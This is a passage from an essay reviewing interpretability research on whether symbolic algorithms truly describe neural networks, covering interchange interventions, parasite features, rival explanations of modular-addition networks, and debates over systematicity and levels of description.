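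Only the two larger models learned the task. But with the flexible map, the algorithm matched untrained models of all four sizes perfectly. It also matched the two smaller models (31 million and 70 million weights) after full training, though less well than before training. So the score did not depend on whether a model could complete the names. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but its score with the flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. Its score with the linear map rose roughly in step with its accuracy.

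A model that fails the task can get a perfect score if few or no swaps use the same input as both base and source. Such a swap changes nothing, so the model gives its usual wrong answer. The theorem's fifth assumption excludes models that fail the task. In the experiments, identical pairs must have been rare or absent, and almost any other swap gives the map a new vector as input. Testing a few identical pairs would have exposed the problem.

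The equality algorithm that merely copies the first item stayed near 50% with every kind of map. With the usual 1,280,000 training swaps, the flexible map did not get above 55% even on those swaps. With only 1,000, it got above 99% on them, probably by memorising them. The trained networks still had a different vector for every input, but in the third layer the closest vectors from inputs with the same P and Q were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differed in P or Q. The identity of the first item could still be recovered in principle, but the map was too small to do this for so many inputs.

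Geiger, Harding and Icard take this as a sign that the theorem's maps are hard to find, and write that reversible networks could not learn them. This is true of the first-item algorithm, but maps of the same kind matched other algorithms to untrained networks. The difficulty of finding such maps is therefore not enough to rule out empty matches.

### Implementation without explanation

Even so, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements any algorithm that matches it under some change of coordinates, however contrived. They argue that such a match lets us, in principle, control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts, and change one variable while leaving the others alone. Some philosophers would allow only natural mappings, or only those that fit an independent theory of what the parts represent. Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that causal explanation, understood as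 answering what-if questions, gives no basis for these restrictions.

But they don't think every true claim of implementation explains much. We see only a small sample of what a system does, and usually want to know what it will do with other inputs, and sometimes how it will behave after further training. A task such as "tell whether these are the same" also has no fixed list of cases. Suppose a child succeeds at the equality task with shapes and faces, and also knows up from down. If the child really compares P with Q, the same procedure should work for two shapes followed by two arrows. If the child fails with arrows, the algorithm explains the earlier success only within a narrow range. In their view, a match explains a system's behaviour to the extent that it carries over to such cases, which is likely only if the algorithm's variables correspond to something the system itself uses.

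According to this reply, the map in the proof can't tell us anything new about what the network will do, because to build it we must already know the algorithm's answer for every combination. But if their definition means that nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm for its task, then saying that a network implements an algorithm tells us almost nothing until someone also shows how far the match generalizes.

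The name-completion experiment tests this reply. In the main version, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. The researchers repeated it on the largest Pythia model, using entirely different names in the test data. The flexible map no longer matched the untrained model but still matched the trained one perfectly. The linear map also did fairly well on the trained model. This is what one would expect if the reply is right, though the result covers only one task and one model size.

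The equality task is less favourable to the reply. Its items are random numbers, so almost every test item was new, but the flexible map still scored over 80% on untrained networks. A network with random weights passes on information about its input, and a flexible map can learn to use that information to work out whether two items are equal. Such a map works on new items because it has learned the rule. Success on new inputs therefore shows that the map and the network together follow the algorithm, but not which of them carries it out.

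The researchers fitted new maps at each stage of training, so their results don't show whether a map fitted at one stage still works after further training. This would be worth testing, because changes to the weights should break a map that relies on their accidental details but may well preserve a variable that the network uses.

### Linear maps that link unrelated features

Restricting the map to rotations or other linear functions avoids the theorem, because such maps can't send every combination to a vector of our choice. But linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that separates the inputs into two groups and one that changes the output. A swap along a line between the two directions then makes the group appear to control the output.

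Their example is a language model that outputs "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose we add a unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but isn't connected to anything later in the network. Let *g* be this unit's activation, −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Let *n* be the activation along the direction that controls the verb. The model outputs "are" if *n* is above 0 and "is" otherwise. If all our subjects are singular, *n* might be −0.5 for each.

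We now rotate these two axes by 45 degrees, which makes the new coordinates (*g* + *n*)/√2 and (*g* − *n*)/√2. If we replace the base's first coordinate with the source's and rotate back, the base's *n* becomes −0.5 plus half the difference between the source's *g* and the base's. The last column shows the verb predicted by the false rule "men take *is*, women take *are*".

| Base | Source | *n* after the swap | Verb | Predicted verb |
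|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | 0.5 | are | are |
| woman | man | −1.5 | is | is |
| man | man | −0.5 | is | is |
| woman | woman | −0.5 | is | are |

The rule is right in three cases out of four, even though the added unit has no effect when the model runs normally. Only the last row shows that the model never followed the rule, because the swap there changes nothing.

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create a match of this kind whenever the two directions exist and the groups are far enough apart:

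gap / spread > (max + *s*) / 2*d*

- *d* measures how far apart the groups are. Along the separating direction, one group lies above *d* and the other below −*d*.
- *s* is the threshold for the output. Along the steering direction, the network gives one answer above *s* and the other below −*s*.
- "Max" is the furthest that any vector lies from zero along the steering direction, and "gap" is the shortest distance from any vector to a threshold.
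- "Spread" is the largest distance between two members of the same group along the separating direction.

To push every vector past the threshold, the map must stretch a difference of 2*d* between the groups to max + *s*. This also stretches the differences within each group, which must stay smaller than the gap, or swaps within a group would change the answer too. A rotation can't stretch anything, so the theorem needs stricter conditions for rotations.

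The researchers looked for such features in real language models. They used a map that rotates the whole vector and then applies any invertible linear function to just two of the new coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, they found a direction through which the subject's gender seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. This direction had a strong effect on sentences not used in the search, while rotations alone had a weaker effect.

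That example is deliberately absurd, but another uses an algorithm that researchers had taken seriously. In 2025, Mueller and others suggested in a benchmark for interpretability methods that a language model might add two-digit numbers using a variable for carrying the one. If it does, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not find this variable in Llama-3.1-8b, but the slightly more flexible map did.

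To see how the match worked, Sutter and colleagues moved the activations to many points in the plane of the two special coordinates and recorded Llama's answers. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For a genuine feature, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the inputs already lay in the regions that produce the matching verb. When they removed the two coordinates from Llama, its accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average (± 0.13 points), so the coordinates may have had a small role, but Llama could clearly add without them. Networks sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this test isn't conclusive either. Llama might still carry the one by some means that this map can't detect.

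The same method could also use the carry to shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which no algorithm for addition requires. In another experiment, the map made a text's sentiment appear to depend on whether the text was about food or entertainment. So directions that the map can use in this way are probably common.

However, whether a feature is a parasite depends partly on judgement. Sutter and colleagues require the two directions to be causally independent, which they admit is hard to define for a neural network. They offer two signs of independence. One is that the features are unrelated in the training data, as gender and verb number are in English. The other is that moving along one direction doesn't affect where the other changes the output. In 2024, Makelov and others had described a related illusion that relied on directions the network doesn't normally use, and critics replied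 that using such directions isn't always a mistake. Parasite features don't require an unused direction, since the network may use both directions, though not together.

### Checks to run

Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Using standard analyses of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. Maxime Méloux and others use this example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) to warn that many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These include methods that score which parts of an input matter, probes, sparse autoencoders (which break activations down into many features, few of them active at once) and even causal analyses. They propose that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, test it against explicit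 alternatives and report its uncertainty.

The simplest alternative explanation for a good match is that the map would fit an untrained network just as well. To test this, we can fit the same kind of map, with the same number of coordinates and training swaps, to several untrained copies of the network. On the name-completion task, the flexible map reached perfect scores on both trained and untrained Pythia models, so that score was no evidence about what training had produced. Using several copies helps because the search for a map can fail. It found no good match in one of five trained versions of the largest Pythia model, even though that version had learned the task. This control may still miss parasite features, since they can rely on directions that arise only in training.

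A second check is to limit the map. We can start with single units, move on to rotations and then to more flexible maps, and report the score for each along with the network's own accuracy. If only a very flexible map succeeds, the match may come from the map rather than the network. But nobody has found a principled limit on flexibility, and researchers never settled a similar debate about how complex probes should be. Some networks use codes that linear maps can't separate. In 2024 Csordás and others trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences, and found that these networks recorded a symbol's position in the size of its vector rather than its direction. A failure with rotations therefore doesn't prove that a variable is absent.

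The held-out inputs should differ in the respect that matters. In the name-completion task, testing on new sentences exposed the empty match only when the names were also new. Depending on the task, we might hold out whole words, kinds of object or ranges of numbers, and compare the trained network with untrained ones on those inputs.

To check for parasite features, we can also run the search with a variable that the task doesn't require, such as gender when choosing the verb form, or a carry that adds seven instead of one. If this variable scores about as well as the proposed one, a high score is no evidence for the proposal. When the network solves the task, we can also remove the coordinates that the map found and see whether the network still succeeds.

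## Choosing between symbolic descriptions that fit equally well

Even if a symbolic description matches a trained network, fails on untrained ones, and needs no mapping more flexible than one to single units, a quite different description may pass the same tests on the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues set out to find how often this happens by training networks so small that a computer could search through the possible explanations.

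### Counting the explanations of a small network

Their first network has two hidden layers of three units and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. To explain it, they first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give every right answer on their own, and tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, about 45,500 in all. Then they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that represented the algorithms' variables with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. Both algorithms passed, in 159 different ways.

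Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the effect levelled off after four gates. The researchers also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits.

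Some of these explanations are compatible. In one circuit, a hidden unit has a high activation if neither input is true, a middling one if exactly one is, and a low one if both are. A logic gate has only two values, so anyone who reads the unit as a gate must choose a threshold. The unit means "not both" if the threshold is low and "neither" if it is high. A three-valued variable for the number of true inputs would make this choice unnecessary.

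Two of the matching formulas, "A or B, and not both" and "not (both, or neither)", differ even less. They match the same two units and differ only in which values of those units count as true and which as false. Méloux and colleagues meant to leave out such trivial variants, but some evidently remain, so their totals overstate the number of real alternatives.

Two circuits in different parts of a network can also both be sufficient for the same behavior, since a network may contain redundant circuits. Descriptions of the two conflict only if someone also claims that the network relies on one and not the other.

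### Adding on a circle

Researchers have disagreed for longer about networks that do modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Clocks work this way: three hours after ten o'clock it is one o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo the prime number 113, and proposed that it does so in four steps:

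1. Place each number *a* on a circle at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*). Here *w* is 2π*k*/113, and the frequency *k* is the number of times the circle goes round as *a* runs through all 113 numbers.
2. Add the two angles with the rule cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*, and a similar rule for the sine.
3. Give every possible answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.
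4. Add up the scores from several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

For example, take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. With *k* = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. The angles add up to 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2. The scores are:

| Frequency | Answer 2 | 1 or 3 | 0 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
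|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| *k* = 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Total | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |

The right answer leads by only 0.38 with one frequency but by 1.60 with two, because wrong answers that score almost as well at one frequency score badly at the other.

The transformer used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores, and replacing the scores with this sum reduced the network's error. When Nanda and colleagues removed these frequencies from the network, it did no better than chance, but removing all the others instead slightly improved its performance.

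### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the Clock and described another that starts from the same circle. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points, which lies inside the circle. The direction of the midpoint from the centre gives half the sum of the angles (or the exact opposite direction), and doubling it gives the whole sum. But if the two numbers lie almost opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre, and its direction is hard to tell. The score for an answer *c* is therefore smaller than the Clock's by a factor that depends on the difference between *a* and *b*:

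|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

Three sums modulo 7 with the same answer show the difference, again with *k* = 1:

| Sum | *a* − *b* | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 + 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 6 + 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Both procedures get all three sums right, so the answers alone cannot distinguish them.

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers that add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each input counts. The other always gave both inputs equal weight. The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which ordinary attention makes possible. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute. The researchers therefore expected the second network to use the Pizza.

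To check, they removed everything from the networks' input vectors except one circle. In the network with equal weights, the Pizza formula then accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for 75%. That network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between *a* and *b*, as the Pizza formula predicts, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With three circles left in place, the network with equal weights was right 91.4% of the time and the ordinary network was always right. Extra circles make the Pizza method more accurate because numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

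This experiment distinguished between two descriptions that agree on every sum, but it covers only networks that arrange numbers on circles. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers did so by their strict measure. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left these for later study. They also tried every input to confirm that the network doubles the angle, but they did not work out how it does this. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) addresses that question and explains the ReLU units as approximating an integral.

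### Attempts to unite the accounts

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. In every architecture tested, nearly every unit in the first hidden layer received a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. Such a unit is active only for some of the possible answers, and units with other frequencies narrow down the answers further.

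The researchers compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime modulus cannot be split into smaller factors as 91 can, so they propose that networks use approximate classes of numbers instead of exact ones. When the modulus was 66, which has smaller factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact classes.

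Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their bound, four random frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every other by a tenth of its own score when the modulus is 59. Eight are enough for the same guarantee when the modulus is 5,900. The number of frequencies in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve. But the bound assumes that the scores are sums of cosines in *a* + *b* − *c*, which is the Clock's formula. The result therefore supports using several frequencies but gives no reason to prefer the remainder theorem to the Clock.

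Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not arise naturally. They prove that if the first-layer units combine a wave in *a* with a wave in *b*, only two arrangements are likely, and neither gives the single circle that the Clock predicts. If the two waves always peak at the same number, the units together encode only the sum of the two points on the circle, which is the Pizza's midpoint at twice the scale. These sums fill a disc. If the peaks are independent, the units encode both points separately, and the values form a torus, the surface of a ring.

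They then examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. Within a group of units with the same frequency, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation in both networks, and both formed a disc. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, except those with a design that receives the two numbers side by side, which formed a torus.

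So the two kinds of transformer are much more alike in this layer than Zhong and colleagues thought, but they may not be identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that one of the older measures still separates them on average, though not in every case. They also report that with ordinary attention, a few units carry an additional wave in *a* + *b*, as the Clock requires. This wave accounts for little of the variation, but it could matter a great deal for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, where the disc holds almost no information. That may be why the network with ordinary attention had no blind spots in the earlier experiment.

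A similar dispute concerned networks that combine permutations (reorderings) of a few objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the Clock to them by replacing rotations of a circle with matrices. Its formula accounted for 95 to 98% of the variation in the scores of networks that add modulo 113, but only 59% in one network that combines permutations of five objects. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) instead describes permutation networks as sorting permutations into classes.

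Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier explanations had missed. They tested their own explanation and the two earlier ones by writing programs that use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without running it on every input. With their own explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, three times faster than by trying every input. With the earlier explanations alone, they could not get a useful guarantee. The two earlier explanations were apparently incomplete, which had made them look like rivals.

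### What non-uniqueness shows

Some researchers conclude that rival descriptions are only models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simpler stand-in for a network that can be used to answer a stated set of questions about the network accurately enough. On this view, if two stand-ins do this equally well, there is no further question of which is correct. This seems right for the two XOR formulas that differ only by exchanging true and false. It is less convincing for the Clock and the Pizza, which predict different results when only one circle is left. Someone who holds this view can add a question about that case to the set, but then the two descriptions no longer do equally well.

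Another view is that the descriptions are compatible because they differ in level of detail. McCracken and colleagues point out that programmers can implement the same search procedure with different data structures. This defence works if we can get the coarser description by leaving detail out of the finer one. "The network adds up periodic scores at several frequencies" follows from both the Clock and the Pizza. We can also leave out which frequencies a network uses, since *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces them to the random initial weights. But the Clock and the Pizza are equally detailed, so they cannot both be the whole truth about the same circle. A network could still use one of them at some frequencies and the other at the rest, as Zhong and colleagues suggest.

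Further interventions may also show which description is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two problems. In underspecification, the data are too weak to distinguish between explanations. This mainly affects methods that only read activations or outputs, and allowing fewer kinds of explanation helps. In overdetermination, the network has several mechanisms that would each be enough, and more targeted interventions are needed. In the XOR network, for example, we could disable one circuit and see whether the rest still gives the right answers. If it does, the correct description includes both circuits. This result is compatible with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's belief that each network contains one ideal explanation, provided that the ideal explanation can describe several mechanisms.

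Interventions settled most of the disagreement over the Clock and Pizza descriptions, and could probably settle many disputes over circuits. They cannot decide between two descriptions that make the same predictions for every intervention. In that case it is hard to say what disagreement remains.

### Comparing networks without naming an algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid having to choose a description by asking whether two networks share an interpretation, without specifying what it is. By their definition, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

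Nobody can list all such networks, so they use an approximation. They take two networks and make variants of each by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour in question. Then they measure how well a linear function can translate one network's activations into another's. If a variant of the first network is no closer to the first than to the second by this measure, the two original networks probably share an interpretation. The score is 1 if these comparisons split evenly and 0 if every variant is closer to the network it was made from.

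To test the score on transformers whose algorithms were known, the researchers wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. The researchers turned each program into a hundred different transformers. Pairs built from the same program scored high. Pairs built from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs built from a sorting program and a counting program averaged 0.01. The score can therefore also indicate how closely two algorithms are related.

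They also applied the method to the name-completion task. Earlier researchers had found that OpenAI's GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights matched one with 160 million, so someone who wants to explain the larger model could study the smaller one.

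However, the method does not remove the problem of non-uniqueness. Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that others had identified to know which parts of GPT-2 and Pythia they could safely change, and a different circuit might have led to different variants. The comparison also depends on a chosen level of detail, and they found that defining equivalence without one leads to absurd results.

### Rules with a defence and rules of habit

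Simplicity is the most common tie-breaker. It has a good defence if researchers limit the complexity of explanations before they start searching, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to contain one that fits by accident. It is harder to defend afterwards. Méloux and colleagues ask why we should reject an entirely different explanation only because it uses one more unit, and in their experiments the simplest explanation was often not unique anyway. Choosing the shortest formula may be convenient, but it is no evidence about which mechanism a network uses. (Whether a description that compresses a network's behaviour has thereby found something real is a separate question.)

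Locality can mean that an explanation matches the network layer by layer, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi require, or that each variable has its own units. The first requirement is reasonable, since a step that happens nowhere in the network cannot affect the output. A preference for the second is harder to defend, because variables in trained networks rarely have their own units. The discs in the addition networks, for example, became visible only when researchers looked at all the units of one frequency together. A preference for familiar procedures is even harder to defend. Adding angles is easier for readers to follow than doubling the direction of a midpoint, but that is not evidence that a network adds angles.

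Prediction is the best-justified criterion for choosing between descriptions, but testing them on new inputs doesn't always separate them. Addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 possible input pairs and XOR has only four, and the rival descriptions get all of them right. They can still differ in what they predict for a damaged network, as the Clock and Pizza descriptions of modular addition do, or in whether they support a proof about the network's accuracy.

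Descriptions that fit equally well can also differ in how well they predict networks that nobody has trained yet. In 2023 Andrey Gromov worked out by hand how an idealised network could do modular addition. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that a unit in a newly trained model matches the wave from this construction almost perfectly. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds periodic features and the rules for adding angles in an image generator that does sums with pictures. Both results are good evidence that networks add numbers using waves. But the Clock and the Pizza both use waves, so neither result by itself favours one over the other.

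## Asking whether the symbolic level is only the neural level renamed

A symbolic description may predict the effect of every intervention, correctly fail to fit untrained networks, and have no remaining rivals, yet still face a philosophical objection. The objection is strongest when the match is perfect. Suppose the rule for the equality task fits a network exactly, so that P (whether the first pair matches) changes when, and only when, certain activations change. If P is those activations under another name, there is only one level, described in two vocabularies. If P is something more, it would explain nothing, because the activations already produce the answer.

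The question of whether neural causes leave symbols any causal role arises only if the symbolic and neural levels are distinct. We therefore need to know whether an exact match between the two would make them one level, and whether symbolic descriptions of networks match them exactly.

### Machines that run on other machines

A virtual machine is a computer that exists only as a program running on another computer. For example, a laptop can run a program that imitates a 1980s games console. The imitated console has its own memory and instructions, and old games run on it as they did on the original, with no added hardware. If one of the console's instructions is to double the number in memory slot 7, the laptop may add the number to itself or move its binary digits one place to the left, which turns 0011 (three) into 0110 (six). Slot 7 may also correspond to different parts of the laptop's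 memory at different times. These differences don't affect the game. The console is a virtual level with its own objects and rules, but it exists only because the laptop runs in a certain way.

Some of the founders of connectionism thought of step-by-step reasoning in a similar way. In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (1986), Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues asked how a network that merely settles into stable patterns of activation could do arithmetic or logic. They used the example of multiplication on paper. Few people can see the answer to 343 × 822, but anyone who has learned the method can see that the first step is to write a 6 under the 3 and the 2. The new pattern on the page then prompts the next step. Each step only requires recognising a pattern, which networks do well, and the paper holds the intermediate results. With practice, people can imagine the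 marks instead of writing them.

The researchers also built a network of 67 units that plays noughts and crosses. Some units become active when a line contains two of the opponent's pieces, and they strongly excite the unit for the blocking move, so the network can block without a written rule for doing so. When the researchers connected this network to a nearly identical one that played the opponent, the two could play whole games with no outside input. The moves and turns belong to a virtual level, since the lower level has only activations that rise and fall.

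Two years later, Smolensky described the mind as running two virtual machines. The conscious rule interpreter follows explicit instructions one at a time, as physics novices do when they apply conservation of energy. The intuitive processor is responsible for perception, fluent speech and an expert's feeling for how to solve a problem.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied the idea to consciousness in his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*. *A Pandemonium of Homunculi* (Gerwitz, 2003) quotes a summary in which many specialist circuits work in parallel, and a "virtual machine in the brain" gives some of their products a larger role, one after another. This serial order is not part of the brain's wiring. According to a review in the London Review of Books, Dennett relied partly on connectionist research to connect the sciences of the mind and the brain. He later added that serial machines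 can also run virtual parallel ones. Conscious Entities' *dennett recants* (2017) criticises that passage as a return to treating the brain as a digital computer.

Artificial neural networks are themselves virtual parallel machines of this kind. As Smolensky noted, researchers usually simulate them on digital computers, which are physical systems that behave like machines with discrete steps. A chip that runs GPT-OSS contains only circuits that do binary arithmetic, not units or layers. If depending on a lower level made a level the same as the lower one, the neural level would be the same as the circuits, just as the symbolic level would be the same as the neural level. Anyone who equates symbols with activations, but doesn't equate activations with circuits, therefore needs a reason other than dependence.

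### Merging the levels in either direction

Even if an exact match did make the two levels one, that would be no reason to give up the symbolic description rather than the neural one. If Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens, then Samuel Clemens is Mark Twain. Someone who cares most about networks can say that P was only ever a pattern of activation, but someone who cares most about symbols can just as well say that the network was only ever a device for working out P and Q.

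Reducing symbols to neural activity is different from eliminating them. McCoy and colleagues illustrate eliminativism with a 2010 paper that calls symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading". An exact match would count against this view, because if P is a pattern of activation, then P exists, just as water still exists after the discovery that it is H₂O. McCoy and colleagues argue that the symbolic structure they found inside networks counts against removing symbols from theories of advanced cognition.

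The opposite merger treats the network as only an implementation of the symbolic level. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that the world has causal structure at many levels and that neurons are real. But they hold that psychology is about the level at which a system's states represent things in the world. They compare a theory of the mind's architecture to a computer's user's manual, which describes the basic operations available but not the electronics. Showing that neurons form a connectionist network therefore doesn't show that thinking works in a connectionist way, because such a network could also implement a symbol system. They conclude that the usual arguments for connectionism make sense only if it is a theory of how the brain implements symbols.

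Smolensky rejected this conclusion but accepted much of the reasoning behind it. If symbolic programs accounted for behaviour exactly and completely, he wrote, connectionist modelling would become mere implementation, which would be a defeat. He argued that the match is not exact, because complete and precise principles exist only at the level of the units. So both sides assumed that an exact match would give the network only a secondary role.

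Smolensky also explained why the ability of networks and computers to simulate each other doesn't settle this question. A computer program that runs a network manipulates symbols, but these stand for activations and weights. The program may have a variable for the activation of a particular unit, but not for the subject of a sentence. So the network doesn't necessarily use symbols for words or ideas just because the program that runs it is symbolic.

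### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument against connectionism as a theory of thought starts from what they call systematicity, a regularity in what people can understand. For example, anyone who understands *John saw Mary* also understands *Mary saw John*.

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) explain how a symbol system accounts for systematicity. Such a system might represent *Ann introduced Bill to Claire* as I(a, b, c), with one symbol for the relation and one for each person. To build this formula, it needs the four symbols and a rule for putting people into the three places. It can then also build I(b, a, c), or *Bill introduced Ann to Claire*. It can draw equally general conclusions, for example by replacing any of the names with "someone". A symbol system in which only Ann can come first would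 need an extra rule, which would need a justification. In a neural network, the vectors for the two sentences may have nothing in common, so a network that can represent one is not guaranteed to be able to represent the other.

Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the argument with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The most efficient way to store it is probably as a list of four items with no internal structure. Suppose that every mind that speaks this language has all four sentences, and none has only three. The list doesn't explain this, because a list could just as well have three items. Analyzing the sentences into two names and a relation does explain it, since either name can fill either place, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 combinations. Goodale and Mascarenhas add that we would need this analysis even if each mind did store a list.

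This last step makes the network look unimportant, because the symbolic explanation seems to hold whatever the underlying mechanism is. But if the minds really store lists, something must keep every list complete. Perhaps each speaker has heard all four sentences, in which case their history explains the pattern and the symbolic analysis only describes it. That history can't explain the pattern in larger languages, because nobody hears every sentence they can understand.

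Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, recount a larger example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A language with ten names and ten predicates has a hundred sentences, such as Fa and Gb. One speaker might know what the twenty words mean and how to combine them, while another might have learned each sentence separately. Both understand the same hundred sentences. But if we teach them a new name, z, in the sentence Fz, the first speaker will also understand Gz, Hz and the rest, while the second will have learned only one more sentence. Evans thought we could also look for this difference in the speakers' internal states. How a speaker stores the language therefore determines whether the symbolic theory is true of that speaker, and is more than an implementation detail.

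### A network that seemed to meet the challenge

In 2023 the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that a network had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They had trained a transformer on many small artificial languages. In one, *dax* might mean a disc of a certain colour and *blicket* might mean "repeat what came before three times", so *dax blicket* would mean three such discs. The transformer received some examples and a new phrase as a single input, and had to produce the right row of discs without further training. One colour word appeared in the examples only on its own, so the transformer had to infer how it combined with the other words.

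Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the transformer that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the examples from the original test but generated a hundred new phrases, and tried each one with every assignment of words to colours. The transformer was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

They examined a phrase of the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", where blue is the colour whose word appeared only on its own. "Red surround blue" gives red, blue, red, and "blue thrice" gives three blues. "After" puts the second part first, so the answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The transformer handled a nearly identical phrase with "blue" in all three places well, but it got this one right for only 46% of 4,320 assignments of words to colours, or 70% if we also accept another way of grouping the words. Shuffling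 the examples raised these figures to 64% and 86%. The choice of colour should make no difference, but in the original order the transformer was right 62% of the time when green replaced blue and only 16% of the time when yellow did.

The transformer also depended heavily on the rules it was trained on, which included rules for repeating something two to eight times. It could learn such rules from new examples, though less reliably for higher numbers. It could not learn to repeat something nine times, or just once. When the researchers trained new models without any rules that produced four discs, these models could not reliably learn to repeat something four times.

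This transformer therefore does not implement the grammar that Lake and Baroni had in mind, and the two don't match exactly enough to be treated as one. Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude more broadly that current networks of standard design neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity. Their experiments don't support such a general claim, because they cover only one kind of model, trained for one task. A different model, GPT-OSS, usually responded correctly when McCoy and colleagues moved a word to a new grammatical position by editing its vectors. Goodale and Mascarenhas also strongly suspect that people would do better than the transformer on the new phrases, but no one tested people on them.

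They also point out that perfect behaviour would not have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn, who never denied that networks can behave systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why no mind understands only one of a pair of sentences like *John saw Mary* and *Mary saw John*. Smolensky tried to answer this with the tensor product representation. If a network builds its vectors from separate symbols and positions, it can represent both sentences for the same reason. But one still has to explain why networks would come to use such vectors. McCoy and colleagues found that ordinary training often produces them, though this doesn't explain why it must.

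### Why implementation need not be "mere"

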